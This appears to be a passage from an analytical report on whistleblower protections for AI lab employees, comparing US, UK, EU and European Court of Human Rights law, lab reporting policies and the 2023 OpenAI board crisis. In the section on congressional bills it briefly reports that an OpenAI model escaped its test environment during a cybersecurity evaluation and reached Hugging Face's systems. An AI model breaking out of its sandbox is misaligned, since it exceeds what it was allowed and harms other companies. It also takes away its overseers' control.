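The rule affects only eligibility for an award. Dodd-Frank still protects a compliance officer from retaliation if she writes to the SEC on the first day. The reasoning behind the wait is that these employees are themselves the internal channel, so a company could never correct itself if they took its problems to the government for an award as soon as they found them. The SEC has paid awards both after the wait and under its exceptions. In 2014 it paid more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance functions whose company had not acted within 120 days of an internal report. The following year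 it paid a compliance officer between $1.4 million and $1.6 million under the exception for substantial financial injury.

It is unclear whether safety staff at an AI lab would count as compliance staff. A researcher who studies how models fail probably would not, but someone whose whole job is to check each release against the company's published framework might. If she hopes for an award, she should assume the 120 days apply to her.

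### Bills in Congress

Outside securities law, federal protection for AI employees has large gaps. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body, because private-sector protections generally cover only reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing.

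The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill by Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, would fill most of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or a person inside the company with supervisory authority or the power to address the misconduct. They could report to any of these first. The bill sets no deadline for the company to answer a report. Its time limits concern retaliation claims. An employee could go to court if the Labor Department has not decided her complaint within 180 days, but no later than ten years after the retaliation.

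One phrase in the bill could be read to require an internal report first. Besides reports of federal law violations and of security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, the bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. A company could argue that it cannot fail to respond to a danger that nobody has told it about. The argument is not very strong, because the employee needs only a reasonable belief, and the bill does not require her to have told the company herself. An employee who had already raised the danger in one internal email would not have to worry about this argument.

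The bill has not become law. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was referred to a Senate committee that month. Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) listed no later action as of June 2026. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of that committee in support. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the full House's version of that bill with a Senate committee's version, so the amendment's fate was still undecided.

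Two other proposals would protect AI employees. Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a bill in October to protect employees who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Those companies presumably include the AI labs. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two House members released in June, would bar retaliation against employees and contractors who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law", in the words of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. As summarized, the draft is narrower than Grassley's bill, because it would not protect an employee who reports a danger that no federal law yet forbids.

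The draft would also restrict state laws on frontier AI for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. According to Trahan's summary, the draft exempts laws of general applicability, so section 1102.5 should remain in force, but SB 53's anonymous process and monthly updates might not. California employees could then gain a federal right to report but lose the only statutory deadline for their employer to answer them.

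### United Kingdom

British law sets an order for reporting more explicitly than American law does, by making the conditions for protection stricter as the disclosure moves further from the employer. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that she is acting in the public interest and that her information tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, and danger to anyone's health or safety.

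Section 43C adds almost no further condition if she tells her employer. She may also go to a "prescribed person", a regulator on an official list, without telling her employer first, if she reasonably believes that the matter falls within the regulator's remit and that her allegation is substantially true. But Parliament and ministers built this list sector by sector, with bodies for subjects such as data protection, competition and workplace safety, so a lab employee worried about a model's capabilities may struggle to find one that fits.

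Section 43G covers disclosures to anyone else, including the press. The worker must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of these conditions:

- She reasonably believes that her employer will subject her to a detriment if she tells the employer or a prescribed person.
- No prescribed person exists for the matter, and she reasonably believes that telling the employer will probably lead to the concealment or destruction of evidence.
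- She has already disclosed substantially the same information to the employer or to a prescribed person.

The second condition answers James. A worker who fears a cover-up is excused from telling her employer, but that fear does not entitle her to go to a reporter if a regulator could receive the report in confidence. Workers at AI labs can rely on this condition more often than workers at a bank, because the list of regulators has gaps for AI labs.

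A single earlier report satisfies the third condition, so the engineer whose manager did not reply has met it if the manager counts as her employer for this purpose. She would then have to show that going further was reasonable. A tribunal would look at whom she told, how serious the failure was and whether it was continuing. It would also consider what the employer had done, or could reasonably have done, about her first report, and whether she had followed the company's own procedure. A month without a reply would more easily justify going further if the model were in use in hospitals than if it were a prototype.

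Section 43H removes these three conditions when the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature". The worker must still believe that the allegation is substantially true, must not seek personal gain, and must act reasonably, especially in her choice of recipient. The section seems to suit catastrophic risks from AI, but relying on it is risky because the failure must actually be exceptionally serious. Her reasonable belief that it was is not enough, and she learns whether a tribunal agrees with her only after she has spoken.

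The word "likely" raises a similar difficulty. It applies to reports of future danger, whoever receives them, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Kraus v Penson* (2003) that it means more probable than not. An employee who thinks a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster may be describing a very serious risk, but on this reading she does not believe the disaster is likely. She would do better to report a breach of a legal obligation, if she can find one. The Act sets no deadline for the employer to respond to a report.

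### European Union

The European Commission's 2018 draft of the whistleblower directive would have required most employees to report internally before going to an authority, with a list of exceptions. The European Parliament objected, and article 10 of the final text, Directive 2019/1937, lets employees go to an authority either directly or after reporting internally.

Article 7 requires member states to encourage employees to report internally first where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the employee believes there is no risk of retaliation. An employee who ignores this advice keeps her protection. Most of the reasons for reporting internally first hold under roughly the same two conditions.

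Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal channel, and article 9 sets deadlines for responding to reports. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and designate an impartial person or department to follow it up. It must tell the employee what it has done or plans to do, and why, within three months of the acknowledgement. If the engineer had used such a channel and heard nothing for a month, her company would be three weeks late in acknowledging her report but would still have time to give her a substantive answer.

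Public disclosure has stricter conditions. Under article 15, the employee must normally have reported to an authority, with or without an earlier internal report, and received no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. Internal reports alone do not meet this condition, however many she made. She may go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She may also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

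The word "appropriate" leaves open what happens when a company or an authority investigates, disagrees with the employee and closes the file. The directive counts closing a procedure as one form of follow-up, so an informed, reasoned decision by leaders not to act will sometimes be an appropriate response. The passing of three months settles whether the response was appropriate only when nobody has done anything meaningful.

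The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, and AI was not clearly one of them. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the directive to infringements of the Act. Article 87 took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. The delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned the rules for high-risk systems and did not affect article 87. The Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025, and the directive protects employees who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities.

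Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Skipping such a test may well infringe that article, and an engineer in a lab's Paris office could now report it to the AI Office without telling anyone in the company. If the test was an extra that the Act did not require, she would probably have no infringement to report. An engineer in San Francisco could use the same reporting tool, but she could not count on European law to protect her job.

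### The European Court of Human Rights

The case law of the European Court of Human Rights comes closest to the ethical debate because the court decides when punishing a whistleblower violates freedom of expression. Its judgments bind the states that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights, including the United Kingdom and every EU member, but not the United States.

In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), Guja, the head of the press department at the Prosecutor General's office, had given a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference in a criminal case. The court held that employees should first go to a superior or another competent authority, and to the public only as a last resort, when the alternatives are clearly impracticable. It made this one of six factors, along with the public interest in the information, its authenticity, the damage to the employer, the employee's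 motive and the severity of the punishment. Guja won although he had not used internal channels. The office had no procedure for such reports, and the Prosecutor General had known about the letters for about six months and had shown no sign of acting.

*Heinisch v. Germany* (2011) concerned an employee who had already used the internal channels. Brigitte Heinisch, a geriatric nurse in Berlin, and her colleagues had told management for almost two years that there were too few staff to care for patients properly. After management rejected a written complaint from her lawyer, she filed a criminal complaint for fraud. Her employer dismissed her, and the German courts ultimately upheld the dismissal. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour, finding that she had no reason to expect further internal complaints to work, and it did not require her to identify a more senior manager she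 could still have tried.

The most important case for AI labs is *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg and gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly the tax returns of multinational companies. The documents helped show how such companies paid very little tax through legal arrangements. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The Grand Chamber, the Strasbourg court's highest formation, ruled 12 to 5 that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression.

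The Grand Chamber repeated that employees should generally use internal channels first, but held that this order is not absolute. An employee may go outside directly if the internal channel is unreliable or ineffective, if he is likely to face retaliation, or if the information concerns "the very essence" of the employer's activity. The tax arrangements at issue were PwC's ordinary and lawful business, so Halet's superiors would have seen nothing to correct. The court accepted that an employee in this position may go to the media if necessary.

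*Halet* excuses whistleblowers from reporting internally first when the concern is about the employer's main business, but it does not settle how far this exception extends. The Luxembourg appeal court had already accepted that the media were Halet's only realistic option, so the Grand Chamber had little need to test the limits of the exception.

Suppose the engineer, who knows that the company skipped a test, works at a lab in London with a researcher who believes that training the next, more powerful model is reckless however carefully the company tests it. The researcher's position resembles Halet's. Training such models is legal and is the company's business, so an internal report would in effect ask the company to give up that business. On a natural reading of *Halet*, the researcher need not report internally before speaking outside.

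The engineer's complaint is different, because the company can run the test and remain an AI company. *Halet* is better read as covering only complaints that the company could not accept while carrying on with its main business. If it also covered hers, on the ground that a model's safety is part of the essence of a lab's activity, it would equally cover a complaint about brakes at a carmaker, and hardly any employee with a serious safety concern would have to report internally. The engineer would therefore have to rely on one of the court's other grounds, such as an unreliable channel or likely retaliation.

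Some labs would object even in the researcher's case. A company may have promised in its safety framework to stop training if a model reaches a certain level of danger, and it may employ people to decide when that has happened. If the researcher has evidence that the model has reached that level, the company has a rule to apply, whereas PwC had no comparable rule for lawful tax planning. The objection seems right in that case, but it is much weaker if the researcher thinks the threshold itself is too high, or if the company has rewritten it whenever a model came close.

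Even if the researcher were excused from reporting internally first, a court would still weigh the public interest in what she revealed, how carefully she had checked it, and the damage to her employer. *Halet* protects the disclosure of lawful but controversial conduct, but the court indicated that the public interest tends to carry less weight in such cases than when an employee reveals a crime. Her case would be stronger if she disclosed a specific document about the next model's risks than if she made a general argument that the industry is dangerous.

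### The rules compared

| Law and recipient | Must she report internally first? | What excuses the internal step | Deadline for the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53: Attorney General or federal authority | No | Not needed | Monthly updates on anonymous internal reports, at large developers only |
| California, section 1102.5: government agency | No | Not needed | None |
| New York, section 740: public body | Yes, to a supervisor | Imminent serious danger; likely cover-up; supervisor knows and will not act; likely physical harm; danger to a minor | None |
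| SEC programme: most employees | No | Not needed | None |
| SEC programme: compliance and audit staff | Only to qualify for an award, with a 120-day wait | Likely substantial financial injury; obstruction of an investigation; senior staff already knew (the wait still applies) | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill): regulator or Congress | No | Not needed | None |
| UK, prescribed person | No | Not needed | None |
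| UK, sections 43G and 43H: press and others | Yes, unless she has told a prescribed person | Expected retaliation; likely cover-up where no prescribed person exists; exceptionally serious failure | None |
| EU directive: authority | No | Not needed | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback within 3 months after that |
| EU directive: public disclosure | No, but normally to an authority first | Not needed; the step to the authority falls away for imminent or manifest danger, risk of retaliation or poor prospects | As above, if she also reported internally |
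| European Court of Human Rights: press | Usually, or to another competent authority | Unreliable channel; likely retaliation; concern about the essence of the employer's activity | None |

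## What internal channels do AI labs offer, and how independent are they?

Californian and European laws now require some AI companies to provide internal reporting channels, but the companies still decide most of how these channels work. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed a stricter standard in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues 2024). All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

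### The Right to Warn letter

The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, since many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signatories also doubted that unusual forms of corporate governance would be enough, since AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They asked the labs to commit to four principles:

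1. A lab will not use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits such as shares.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
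4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle includes an exhaustion condition. The signatories accept that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first once one exists, but think they should remain free to go to the public until then. De George starts from a duty to report internally and then allows exceptions, whereas the principle expects employees to report internally first only if the company has provided an adequate process. That process is also only partly internal, since regulators and an outside body can receive the report too, so nobody at the company could suppress it.

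In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, gives examples of good and bad practice at an imaginary company. In a good process, an anonymous report goes at the same time to every director, to a regulator if the subject is relevant to it, and to a technical expert at a government body without regulatory powers. In a bad one, a hotline reaches a single director, who can identify the caller and keep embarrassing concerns quiet. In another example, an employee called Eve reports through an anonymous process that promises a response within 30 days, hears nothing, and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as possible. Saunders thinks the company should not punish her. He does not defend her in a version where she ignores a working process and posts a rant containing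 the company's intellectual property.

A lab cannot fully meet this standard alone, because it cannot make a regulator competent. Read literally, the fourth principle would let an employee take a fairly minor concern to the press whenever any part of the process was missing. The signatories limit this by asking employees not to release confidential information unnecessarily, and Saunders says the four principles still need to be worked out in detail. It seems more reasonable to treat the standard as a matter of degree, so that a company's claim to hear concerns first weakens as more of the process is missing.

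### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI first published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after reports that it had threatened to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign non-disparagement agreements. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January 2026, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It has separate procedures for misconduct and for what OpenAI calls AI Safety Concerns.

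Misconduct includes fraud, harassment, security breaches and intentional violations of OpenAI's rules on developing, testing or using AI safely. An employee can report it to her manager, Compliance, HR, the legal department, security investigators or the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. After a check for conflicts of interest, an investigator, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security, collects documents, interviews the people involved and works out whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The employee gets an update within 30 days of her report, unless there are extenuating circumstances.

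At OpenAI, an AI Safety Concern is any good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI wants employees to discuss these concerns first in the ordinary course of research and product launches, but they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If so, Compliance can close the matter. Otherwise, it can escalate the concern to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

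If the engineer's lab used this policy, a lot would depend on how Compliance classified her report. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it handles severe risks, as an example of a safety concern. But deliberately skipping a test that company policy requires also fits the definition of misconduct. If Compliance classified her report as misconduct, it would get an investigator and a finding on whether somebody broke the rule. If Compliance classified it as a safety concern, the review could end with the conclusion that the executive who cancelled the test had the authority to do so and knew the relevant facts. She might learn little more than that the review was over.

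A good argument for the lighter procedure is that many safety disputes are disagreements between well-informed people about an uncertain risk, and a compliance officer is badly placed to overrule the researchers. OpenAI says resolving these concerns can be "a high context endeavor", and it asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. These criteria come close to defining a considered refusal, meaning a decision by informed leaders, with reasons, not to act on a concern. They are sensible, but OpenAI applies them to its own decisions and offers no formal appeal. They also suit a dispute about how dangerous a model is much better than a complaint that a test was skipped, where there is a plain fact to establish.

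OpenAI's policy has no separate procedure for allegations against an executive. The main safeguards are the conflict check and the possibility that OpenAI will notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious enough. In a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's regular assessment of AI companies, OpenAI answered that employees can also report to a director or a board committee. The policy lists neither as a recipient, so an employee who relied on it alone might not know about this option.

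OpenAI employees may go to any outside authority without first reporting internally or telling the company. OpenAI gives Congress, the SEC and the California Attorney General's hotline as examples. Contractors, however, are expected to tell their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

OpenAI lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct and mentions protected public disclosure only in the appendix for the EU. By the standard of the Right to Warn letter, OpenAI's employees would still be free to go public, because the company's reporting process is incomplete. A report reaches the board only if someone escalates it, and reaches a regulator only if the employee contacts one directly. No independent technical body receives it.

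### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's policy became public as well in December 2025, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin-based nonprofit that supports concerned insiders. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing dangerous capabilities. A separate internal policy covers illegal conduct and breaches of other company rules.

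Anthropic's employees can report anonymously through software from the company NAVEX. Under the December 2025 version of Anthropic's reporting policy, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, one of the company's co-founders. Reports about Kaplan's conduct went to Anthropic's president. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that a February 2026 update added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

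This policy would suit the engineer if the framework required the test, because she would not have to argue whether her report was a safety concern or misconduct. But she would have less idea of when to expect an answer. The Future of Life Institute gave the March 2026 version no points for acknowledging reports within seven days or for giving feedback within three months. The monthly updates required by SB 53 would partly make up for this for the employees it covers.

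Google has not published a whistleblowing policy for Google DeepMind. Its public code of conduct lists several channels and forbids retaliation. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, Google said that under its internal rules it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches a final outcome within 90. If Google misses a deadline, the employee may escalate to its leadership and to regulators or other external parties.

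In an unusually helpful answer, Google describes a point at which it accepts that an employee has waited long enough. If these rules applied to the engineer, the company would already have missed two deadlines after a month of silence. But outsiders cannot read the rules, so they cannot tell which "external parties" Google means or how an employee shows that the company missed a deadline.

Meta also keeps its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy internal, but summarises it in its code of conduct. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a further procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic dangers. Employees would be able to report anonymously, and every report would eventually go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

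xAI's channels are narrower. In the 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, the company answered that its policy explicitly covers violations of laws and regulations, but did not select breaches of its own safety framework or safety concerns that break no rule. Employees can report to their manager, HR or the general counsel. An engineer there would not have to prove that skipping the test was illegal, since xAI answered that its policy protects reports made in good faith or with reasonable cause. But she would still need some reason to think that it was illegal before she could be confident that the policy protected her.

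Much less information is public about other labs. The Future of Life Institute found no public reporting policy at the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, and only brief statements from Alibaba and the French company Mistral. Alibaba directs reports to a compliance officer, and Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel.

### How the policies score

The Future of Life Institute scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. It took most of them from the EU whistleblowing directive, the international standard ISO 37002 and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and added some about AI. The criteria fall into five groups: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the whistleblowing system, and provisions specific to AI safety. A company gets 0 on any criterion for which there is no information.

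| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Investigations, July 2026 | Impartial recipient, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3 | 5 |
| Google | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6 | 3 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2 | 3 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3 |

The July 2025 figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which scored the ISO standard at 8.35 for comparison.

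The labs do much better at receiving reports than at dealing with them. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scores of 7 or 8 for their channels, but only 1, 2 and 3 for their investigations. All three scored 0, both then and in July 2026, for oversight of the system, which covers things such as outside audits, staff training and statistics on what happened to reports. Only Google got any points for letting an employee appeal. At the other labs, an employee who disagrees with the reply has probably reached the end of that channel, although she may be able to try another one.

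The overall scores should not carry much weight, because they partly measure how much a company has disclosed. Anthropic's score almost doubled between the July and December 2025 editions. The company had answered survey questions about its policy, but the policy was still not public when the institute collected evidence for the December edition. Once the policy was public, Anthropic's score for protecting responsible disclosure to the media fell from 10 to 0, and its score for a separate channel for complaints about executives fell from 7 to 0. Google's marks still rest on its own survey answers, so its 8 for having an impartial recipient deserves less confidence than it would if employees and outsiders could read the rules.

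Some marks also look wrong. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication in July 2026, although OpenAI's policy describes this feature of its Integrity Line. It gave OpenAI 10 for a separate channel for complaints about executives, which the policy does not include. The overall score is an average of the five groups, so correcting the first mark alone would raise OpenAI from about 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google. Differences of this size between the top three companies mean very little, and the gap between them and xAI is more informative.

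AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies* cites an evaluation with a different ranking, which placed Google among the bottom three of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands for their whistleblowing systems. The page also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, which found that 54 per cent published statistics about their whistleblowing cases. None of the leading AI labs does so. Anthropic has promised to monitor its system and have it reviewed internally and externally, but it has not committed to publishing the results. Without figures on how many reports employees made, how many the company upheld and how many of those employees later left, outsiders cannot tell whether a good policy works or managers ignore it.

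### Do employees know about the channels and trust them?

AIWI reports that a large share of the current and former insiders it interviewed did not know about their company's internal system or did not understand it. Some employees suspected that reporting a concern would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when an employee took the training on internal whistleblowing. If that is accurate, employees at that company had a reason to avoid finding out how the channel worked.

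The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, gives rougher numbers. Most of the insiders AIWI surveyed did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half doubted they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, and more than 90 per cent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

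AIWI's campaign page does not give a sample size, which makes these percentages hard to interpret. Koch describes the organisation's early research as conversations with 170 governance researchers "and some insiders", so the number of lab employees may have been small. People who answer a survey from a whistleblower support group are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues. AIWI collected these answers before Anthropic published its policy and SB 53 took effect. The findings are good evidence that some employees at the labs don't know or trust their channels, but we can't tell from them how common this is. AIWI has also been running a survey with Coventry University, open to staff at six labs, and has promised to publish a report.

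AIWI's *Publications* reports that every respondent in its research lacked confidence that a government would understand their concerns or act on them. Employees who feel this way have a stronger reason to want the internal channel to work, since the obvious alternative looks no better to them. The finding is about governments, so it doesn't show that nobody at the labs trusts their employer.

An employee who has read the policy may still not know whether she can rely on it. She can quickly look up the address of the Integrity Line, but finding out who decides the pay and promotion of the people who answer it takes much longer.

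### Who controls the recipients?

How independent a channel is depends on whom the employee accuses. A compliance officer at a lab can probably deal fairly with a complaint about a research manager, because the manager has no say over her job. A complaint about the chief executive is much harder for her to handle fairly, because the chief executive can usually have her replaced, even if the reporting policy is carefully written.

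Safety staff understand the technical evidence better than compliance staff, but they may work for the people who run research. When Kaplan received Anthropic's reports, he was also the company's chief science officer. Meta's planned procedure sends every report to the Chief AI Officer, who presumably has a large say in what the company builds and when to release it. At OpenAI, senior leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The institute also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment independently of executives.

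The companies have a reasonable case for sending reports to senior technical leaders. A head of research can understand an evaluation log and stop a release on the same day, whereas an outside director might need a week to learn what the test was for. If the engineer's manager skipped the test without telling anyone, a recipient like Kaplan might be the best person in the company to hear about it. The arrangement fails if the head of research approved the release schedule that left no time for the test, because he would be judging his own decision.

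Anthropic's rule that reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to the president provides some independence, because the president does not report to the officer and can overrule him. But in December 2025 the president was Daniela Amodei, who had founded the company with Kaplan, the officer, and whose brother Dario was its chief executive. She might well have been fair, but an employee who wanted to accuse any of the three would still have had reason to look for someone less closely connected to them.

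At OpenAI, the recipient furthest from management in the policy is the Safety and Security Committee. According to the Future of Life Institute, the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and oversees safety and security across the business. The nonprofit's board, not the company's managers, therefore appoints its members. The separation is incomplete, because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, sat on the nonprofit's board when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

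A bigger problem is that, under the policy, Compliance decides whether to escalate a safety concern to the committee. Some filter is necessary, since part-time directors cannot read every argument about every model. But Compliance staff are company employees, so the committee may never learn of the concerns that would most embarrass their superiors. OpenAI could easily fix much of this by letting employees write to the committee directly, or by sending it a list of the concerns that Compliance closed without escalating. SB 53 already requires something similar, though only for reports made through its own process.

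Anthropic has a more unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Future of Life Institute describes it as having five members with no financial stake in the company, who choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. The company created the Trust so that the board could put safety and the public benefit ahead of short-term commercial pressure. The Trust does this by selecting and removing directors, and it was designed to choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority.

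A director chosen by the Trust is probably the most independent person inside Anthropic to receive a complaint about a founder. The Trust itself is further removed from the founder, but it supervises the company mainly by choosing directors and would probably have to ask the board to look into a specific complaint.

This independence depends on rules that, as of June 2026, large majorities of stockholders could change. The majority they needed rose as the Trust gained power. The Future of Life Institute describes the structure as explicitly experimental.

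Stockholders can change the Trust's powers. Anthropic can fairly argue that it needs some way to correct the experiment if it works badly, but a trustee or director deciding how hard to press a complaint about a founder would presumably know that the stockholders have this power.

Employees also need a way to reach these directors. In the policy AIWI described in December 2025, reports went to Kaplan or to the president, and the Future of Life Institute gave the March 2026 version no points on providing a separate channel for complaints about executives. An employee who wanted to tell a Trust-elected director about a founder's conduct might have to find out which directors the Trust had elected and then write to one without a formal procedure to protect her.

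## What did the 2023 OpenAI board crisis show about reporting to a board?

In the autumn of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent directors a memo accusing Sam Altman, the chief executive and a founder, of lying. Most of the memo's evidence came from the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

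Much of the evidence about these events comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the main participants testified in depositions and at a trial in spring 2026. Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was not about whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman. Altman testified that he disagreed with the witnesses who described him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

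Almost everyone who testified has an interest in how the events are told. Sutskever and Murati have both founded AI companies since, and Sutskever still has a financial interest in OpenAI.

### The board's powers

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that built and sold its models. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in that business. A filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), puts Microsoft's share of the profits at 49 per cent. But a nonprofit has no owners, so Microsoft had no vote on who ran OpenAI.

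David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of a nonprofit board's job. According to Piedmont Exedra, a California news site, he said that the board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, worked for the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were outsiders. The outsiders were one vote short of a majority, so they could dismiss Altman only if an insider joined them. Sutskever wrote the complaint and also held the deciding vote on it, which makes his case very different from an ordinary employee's.

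The board was much weaker in its access to information. In a May 2024 podcast interview, which was not under oath, Toner called the chief executive a board's "main conduit to the company". OpenAI's board did not take orders from Altman, but it relied on him for most of what it knew, so it was only a partly independent channel for complaints about him.

### What the directors were not told

Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* includes a transcript of Toner's interview. She said that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how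 well those processes worked.

Toner later repeated the point about ChatGPT under oath. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) quotes her as saying she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". The claim about the fund is partly disputed, as Altman said he did not benefit from it, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of press reports.

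In her deposition, extracts of which Heath published, McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the dismissal. Two were the launch of ChatGPT and a false claim by Altman that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board. The other four concerned safety:

- Altman said that the Deployment Safety Board, a committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft, had approved three changes to the model GPT-4. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Toner later learned that it had approved only one.
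- He did not tell the directors that a test version of GPT-4 had gone out in India without the committee's review.
- He said that the legal department had decided that a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the committee's review. Murati testified that this was false, as Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported.
- He delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board.

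The India test closely resembles the engineer's case, except that the chief executive is known to have kept from the board the fact that the review was missing. An employee who told a director would have given the board information it could not count on getting from Altman. This is a good reason to tell even a distant and badly informed board, since its directors most need to hear from someone other than the chief executive.

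### Murati's complaints and Sutskever's wait

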